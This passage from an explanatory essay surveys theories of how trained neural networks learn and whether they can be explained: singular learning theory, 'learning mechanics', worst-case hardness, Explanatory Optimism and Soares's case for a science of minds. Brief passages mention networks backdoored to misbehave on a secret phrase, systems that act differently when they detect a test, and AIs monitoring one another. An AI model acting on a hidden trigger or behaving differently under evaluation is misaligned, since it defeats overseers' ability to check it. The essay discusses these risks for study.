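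They then trained a transformer on symbols from the source and recorded the 64 activations in its final layer for every possible input. They used linear regression to find the plane in this 64-dimensional space that best matched the calculated beliefs. When they projected the activations onto this plane, the fractal appeared.

A regression on 64 numbers might produce a chosen shape by accident, so the researchers fitted it on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the other 80 per cent. The fractal appeared again. They also ran the regression at several stages of training and saw the shape emerge gradually. They then shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as a target but broke its connection with the network's input. This time the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

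A second source emitted two random digits and then a third that was 1 only if the first two differed. There are 36 possible beliefs about this source, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The predicted arrangement appeared in all the layers taken together, but not in the final layer alone. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-digit predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. The theory allows the arrangement to be missing from the final layer, because that layer has to represent only the prediction for the next digit. It does not specify which layers should hold the beliefs.

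This is impressive evidence for a general theory, because nobody would have thought to look for that fractal without one. But the regression is a kind of probe, so we would need an intervention to show that the network uses these beliefs.

Applying the theory to a language model is much harder, because nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English. If a text depended on 20 yes-or-no facts, its source could have over a million states, and an exact belief about them could need that many numbers. A real model has to approximate, and a theory of perfect prediction doesn't determine which distinctions the model will drop. The Othello networks that Vafa's team tested tended not to distinguish between boards that allowed the same next moves, though Shai's transformers kept distinctions of that kind.

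### Stages of training

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much freedom a network's weights have near a solution. Suppose one network has a single weight and a loss of *w*², and another has a single weight and a loss of *w*⁴. Both do best at *w* = 0. To keep the loss below 0.0001, the first weight has to stay within 0.01 of zero, while the second can move up to 0.1 away. For a loss below *ε*, the allowed range is proportional to

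*ε*^*λ*

where *λ*, the *learning coefficient*, is 1/2 for the first network and 1/4 for the second. A lower coefficient means that more settings of the weights do almost equally well. In an ordinary statistical model, *λ* is half the number of parameters. It can be much lower in a neural network, because many changes to the weights make no difference to what the network does.

The theory makes its predictions about a Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the weights and favours those that fit the data. Roughly speaking, after *n* examples it favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

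*n* × *loss* + *λ* × log *n*

With few examples, a crude solution with a low coefficient can have the lower total. As examples accumulate, the first term grows faster than the second, and a more accurate but more complex solution eventually has the lower total. If the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower per example and its coefficient is 5 higher, the change comes at about 4,200 examples. The relative weight the learner gives the two solutions depends exponentially on the difference between their totals, so once one total is clearly lower, that solution soon has nearly all the weight.

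Researchers in developmental interpretability, a field that grew out of mechanistic interpretability, want to use this theory to understand training as a series of such transitions. A jump in the learning coefficient could reveal a transition even if the loss hardly changed. Researchers would then know when to look inside the network, which is useful if they can study only a few moments of a long training run.

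Watanabe's theory describes a learner that weighs all possible parameter settings as the data grow, whereas gradient descent follows one path from one starting point. Applying the theory to ordinary training therefore requires separate evidence. Researchers can detect from a single number that a network's structure has changed without learning what the new structure does. A sudden change in performance may also follow a gradual change in structure. In Nanda's modular addition network, the test loss dropped abruptly only after the circular algorithm had been growing for thousands of passes through the training data.

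### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues think this kind of work is becoming a science, which they call "learning mechanics". They want it to start from first principles and make numerical predictions about training that experiments can refute, as mechanics does for moving objects. It would mostly describe averages over many weights and examples. Because researchers can already record everything that happens in training, Simon's team thinks the main obstacle is complexity, since billions of weights affect one another in ways that depend on the data.

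One of their best examples concerns the step size *η*. Suppose the loss near a solution is ½*hw*², where *h* measures how sharply it curves. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies *w* by

1 − *ηh*

With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so *w* overshoots zero but gets closer to it each time. With a curvature of 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and each overshoot is larger than the last. The overshoots grow whenever the curvature is above 2/*η*, which here is 20.

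When researchers trained several kinds of network on all their data at once, the curvature in the steepest direction rose to roughly this boundary, 2/*η*, and stayed there. Later work explained that training doesn't break down because the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the curvature again. So someone who knows only the step size can predict this curvature even in a network with a huge number of weights. But theorists still can't explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in the first place in realistic networks.

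Some of this theory has practical uses. One set of rules specifies how the step size and starting weights should change as a network gets wider, so developers can tune a small network and use almost the same settings for a large one. Other regularities are well established but unexplained. A model's loss falls smoothly as its size, data and computing power increase, but no theory can reliably predict how steeply it will fall in realistic cases. The blog post *thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field, suggests that predicting this steepness would be an unusually good test of a theory, because it is a single number that depends on the data, the network's design and the training method together.

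A more critical post, *Quick Paper Review*, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. According to the review, learning mechanics has mostly explained results people already knew. The main exception is the rules for wider networks, which researchers could have found by experiment or with toy models. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with large language models. The reviewer's more serious objection is that learning mechanics offers no hope of discovering the algorithm inside any particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one.

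Simon and colleagues largely accept that last point. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Meanings are hard to put into equations. It would be hard, for example, to write a formula that distinguishes photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Simon and colleagues offer interpretability researchers help with foundations. A theory of training might establish when features really are directions in a network's activations, or explain why a circuit forms.

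One reader of the review suggested that the complexity that matters may lie in the data, since sophisticated theories of the learning process have explained little about the largest models. The reviewer replied that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so the learner must matter too, and asked why we should assume that an adequate explanation exists in either the data or the learner. Shai's experiment partly supports the reader, because the fractal came entirely from the data source. The researchers could predict it only because they had written the source themselves, which shows how much a theory of data would have to supply.

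### Questions that are hard in the worst case

The theory of computation also gives one general reason to doubt that people can explain trained networks. Suppose a network's inputs are zeros and ones. A neuron that outputs max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so it computes "*a* and *b*". Another can compute "not *a*" as 1 − *a*. We can combine these two kinds of neurons to build a network for any logical formula, however complicated.

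Such a network then outputs a 1 for some input only if some combination of inputs makes the formula true. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether such a combination exists the satisfiability problem, and they know of no method that avoids an enormous search in every case. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer testing a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour is at least as hard. If the network never outputs a 1, that circuit has no parts, so anyone who could always find the smallest circuit could also solve satisfiability.

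This rules out a fast method that works for every possible network, unless computer scientists are badly wrong about satisfiability. But it has little bearing on the networks that training produces. The hardest formulas are ones people designed to be hard. Programs routinely solve practical formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, because those contain regularities that a search can exploit. Gradient descent has to find a network by small improvements, which probably keeps it away from many of the worst cases. Simon's team likewise wants learning mechanics to prioritize accurate predictions about typical networks over strict guarantees about the worst ones.

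That reply works well for a science of typical networks but less well for safety. A person could train a network to behave badly only when its input contains a secret phrase, and a capable system might behave differently when it detects a test. Checking that a network *never* does a certain thing is much like solving a satisfiability problem, and the network in question could be hard to analyse even though most are easier.

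### Several explanations of one network

Even when an explanation fits a network, a different one may fit too. Suppose a small network reads two digits, each 0 or 1, and has two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

The network outputs *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, which is 1 if exactly one of the digits is 1, and 0 otherwise. One researcher might explain this as logic. The first neuron detects that at least one digit is 1, the second detects that both are, and the network computes "at least one, but not both". Another might explain it as counting. The first neuron counts the ones, and the second subtracts two if the count reaches two. Both explanations give the right output for all four possible inputs.

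We can distinguish the logical account from the counting account by setting both digits to 1 and forcing the second neuron to zero. If the logical account were right, the network would detect that at least one digit is 1 but not that both are, so it should output 1. If the counting account were right, it should output the uncorrected count, 2. The formula gives 2, so counting is the better explanation.

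Ayonrinde and Jaburi build a similar requirement into their definition of a good explanation. They call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at every layer, so matching the output is not enough. The logical account fails this requirement too, because it gives the first neuron the same value whether the input has one 1 or two. They think a network has an ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure, which they call its "ur-explanation", and they argue that it is unique.

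In larger networks, researchers can't try every intervention, so several explanations may fit the results of every test so far, as happened with the rival accounts of shuffling. This doesn't necessarily rule out a theory, because two such explanations may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail, and then both can be useful. The problem is serious when they predict different results in untested cases, because someone who knows only one of them will be confident in a prediction that the evidence doesn't support.

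### Contents that may not compress

A third doubt is that a capable system may contain too much for any theory to capture. To deal with the world, it needs to store street names, irregular verbs and the side effects of drugs, and it can't derive most of these from the others. The "bitter lesson" of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is that general methods with plenty of computing power tend to beat systems that rely on researchers' own understanding. If he is right, the rules people hope to find may not be what makes these systems work.

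On this view, the only short description of a language model may be the recipe for making it, which is to train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text by adjusting its weights with gradient descent. Apart from the text, that recipe fits on a few pages. But someone would have to carry out the training to find out from the recipe what the model will do. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if running it is the quickest way to learn its outcome. A network could be irreducible in this sense even though every step of its training is simple and known.

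Thermodynamics again suggests a reply, since the pressure of a gas is easy to predict even though nobody can follow its molecules. Simon and colleagues expect something similar for networks, and think a theory should leave out detail on purpose. As evidence, they cite image generators with different designs that produced nearly identical pictures when started from the same random noise. If training were irreducible in every respect, we would have no reason to expect this agreement. *thoughts on learning mechanics* makes the same argument, citing how different networks converge on similar functions.

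How much this helps depends on which properties people want to predict. The reader who argued for a theory of data, in the discussion of *Quick Paper Review*, pointed out that statistical physics has been very good at separating properties that depend on detail from those that don't. Many substances behave like a gas under the right conditions, whatever their molecules are like, but when a piece of metal will crack can depend on its particular flaws. A model's average error seems not to depend on such details, but whether the model has one dangerous exception to its usual behaviour may depend on them. A theory could therefore predict average error very well and still leave engineers to inspect each model for flaws.

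Compression alone would not be enough for understanding, because people need a description that is short when expressed in terms they can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document but generally doesn't make it easier to understand.

### Explanatory Optimism

Researchers who try to explain networks rely on the assumption that people can understand the algorithms by which trained networks generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. The conjecture concerns only generalisation, so a model's store of unrelated facts doesn't count against it.

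The principle combines the claim that a network which generalises contains an algorithm with a reasonably short description and the claim that people can understand that algorithm. There is some reason to believe the first claim, because a network that does well on new cases must have captured a regularity, and regularities make short descriptions possible. However, the network may not have captured the regularity neatly. Modular addition supports both claims, but it is a favourable example.

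A network that performs well on new inputs but has no description much shorter than its weights would be evidence against the first claim. ARC's 432-weight network, which ARC's researchers could only partly explain, is a candidate. But someone may still explain it fully, and no general procedure can prove that an object has no shorter description. The case against the claim will probably have to rest on many failed attempts to explain small networks, and it will be stronger if the failures continue as methods improve.

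Clear evidence against the second claim would be easier to find. Suppose a computer produced an explanation that passed every intervention and allowed a short proof of the network's accuracy, but experts who had studied it for years still couldn't use it to predict new cases. That would be a good explanation that people could not grasp. ARC's plan to turn weights into estimates automatically might one day produce such cases. A defender could answer that people need better teaching, and Ayonrinde has proposed methods for teaching them machine concepts, but that answer would become less convincing with each failed attempt to teach the explanation.

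Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some networks memorise their answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". This is realistic, but defenders of the principle could then exclude any network that nobody can explain by saying it never contained a proper algorithm. To prevent this, people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as generalising, such as a certain accuracy on new inputs. By that standard, ARC's network would probably count, and so would many language models that do arithmetic with large collections of heuristics.

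The principle could also hold for only some abilities. People might come to understand how a model adds numbers or plans a rhyme, but never how it judges whether a business plan is sensible. Knowing which abilities can be understood would then be much more useful than a single yes or no about whether networks are understandable.

### Whether safety needs a science of minds

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people have little chance of controlling AI smarter than themselves without a science of artificial minds. He argues that AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of thought, and that most gave up when larger networks and more data worked better. He considers interpretability an important start, but thinks the field is very far from what is needed.

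His standard for success is demanding and fairly concrete. Researchers should be able to write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before, and to identify a system's strange weaknesses before anyone finds them by trial and error. Meeting this standard would have meant, for example, predicting from KataGo's internal structure that it misjudges rings of stones. Researchers have done some of the first kind of work, such as setting the weights of a curve detector by hand, but only for small parts of what networks do.

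Part of Soares's argument is about institutions. Suppose a regulator has to decide which company may build a more powerful system. One company reports that its model rarely uses offensive language, another that its tests show the model can't yet deceive people, and a third that it will have several AIs watch one another. He expects that without an accepted theory, the regulator couldn't reliably tell which of these measures would still work in a more capable system. If several research groups had theories whose predictions had already proved correct, the regulator could at least ask what each theory implied about the next system.

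Soares doesn't simply recommend more of this research, because he expects it to make AI more capable before it makes AI safe. Someone who understands how a network works will also see where it is inefficient. Like Yudkowsky in 2008, he also warns that success on weaker systems may not carry over to a much stronger one. He would prefer to stop building more powerful systems altogether.

Other researchers think he sets the wrong standard. Deep learning succeeded without a theory of minds, and some of them expect ordinary engineering to make AI controllable without one too. They also doubt that his history is fair. Chemistry was a science long before anyone could derive it from physics, and today's researchers have real systems to experiment on, which early AI theorists lacked. One of their more precise objections is that the kind of understanding needed depends on the goal. Rewriting a network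 as an efficient program would require knowing its algorithms in detail, but training a network that behaves well in new situations might only require knowing how certain broad properties depend on the data and the training method. Learning mechanics aims at knowledge closer to the second kind, though it doesn't yet cover properties such as honesty.

Simon and colleagues point out that people built steam engines before they had thermodynamics, and that trial and error with aeroplanes helped to motivate aerodynamics. On that record, we should expect the theory of a new technology to arrive late, so the lack of a theory of trained networks today is no sign that one will never come. But engineers could examine a burst boiler and build a stronger one. Soares believes that the first serious failure of a superhuman AI may leave nobody able to try again. In that case, people need at least the relevant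 part of the theory before they build the system, when they can test it only on weaker ones. Many of his critics expect smaller failures to come first and to teach people what they need to know, which would let theory follow practice as it did with engines.
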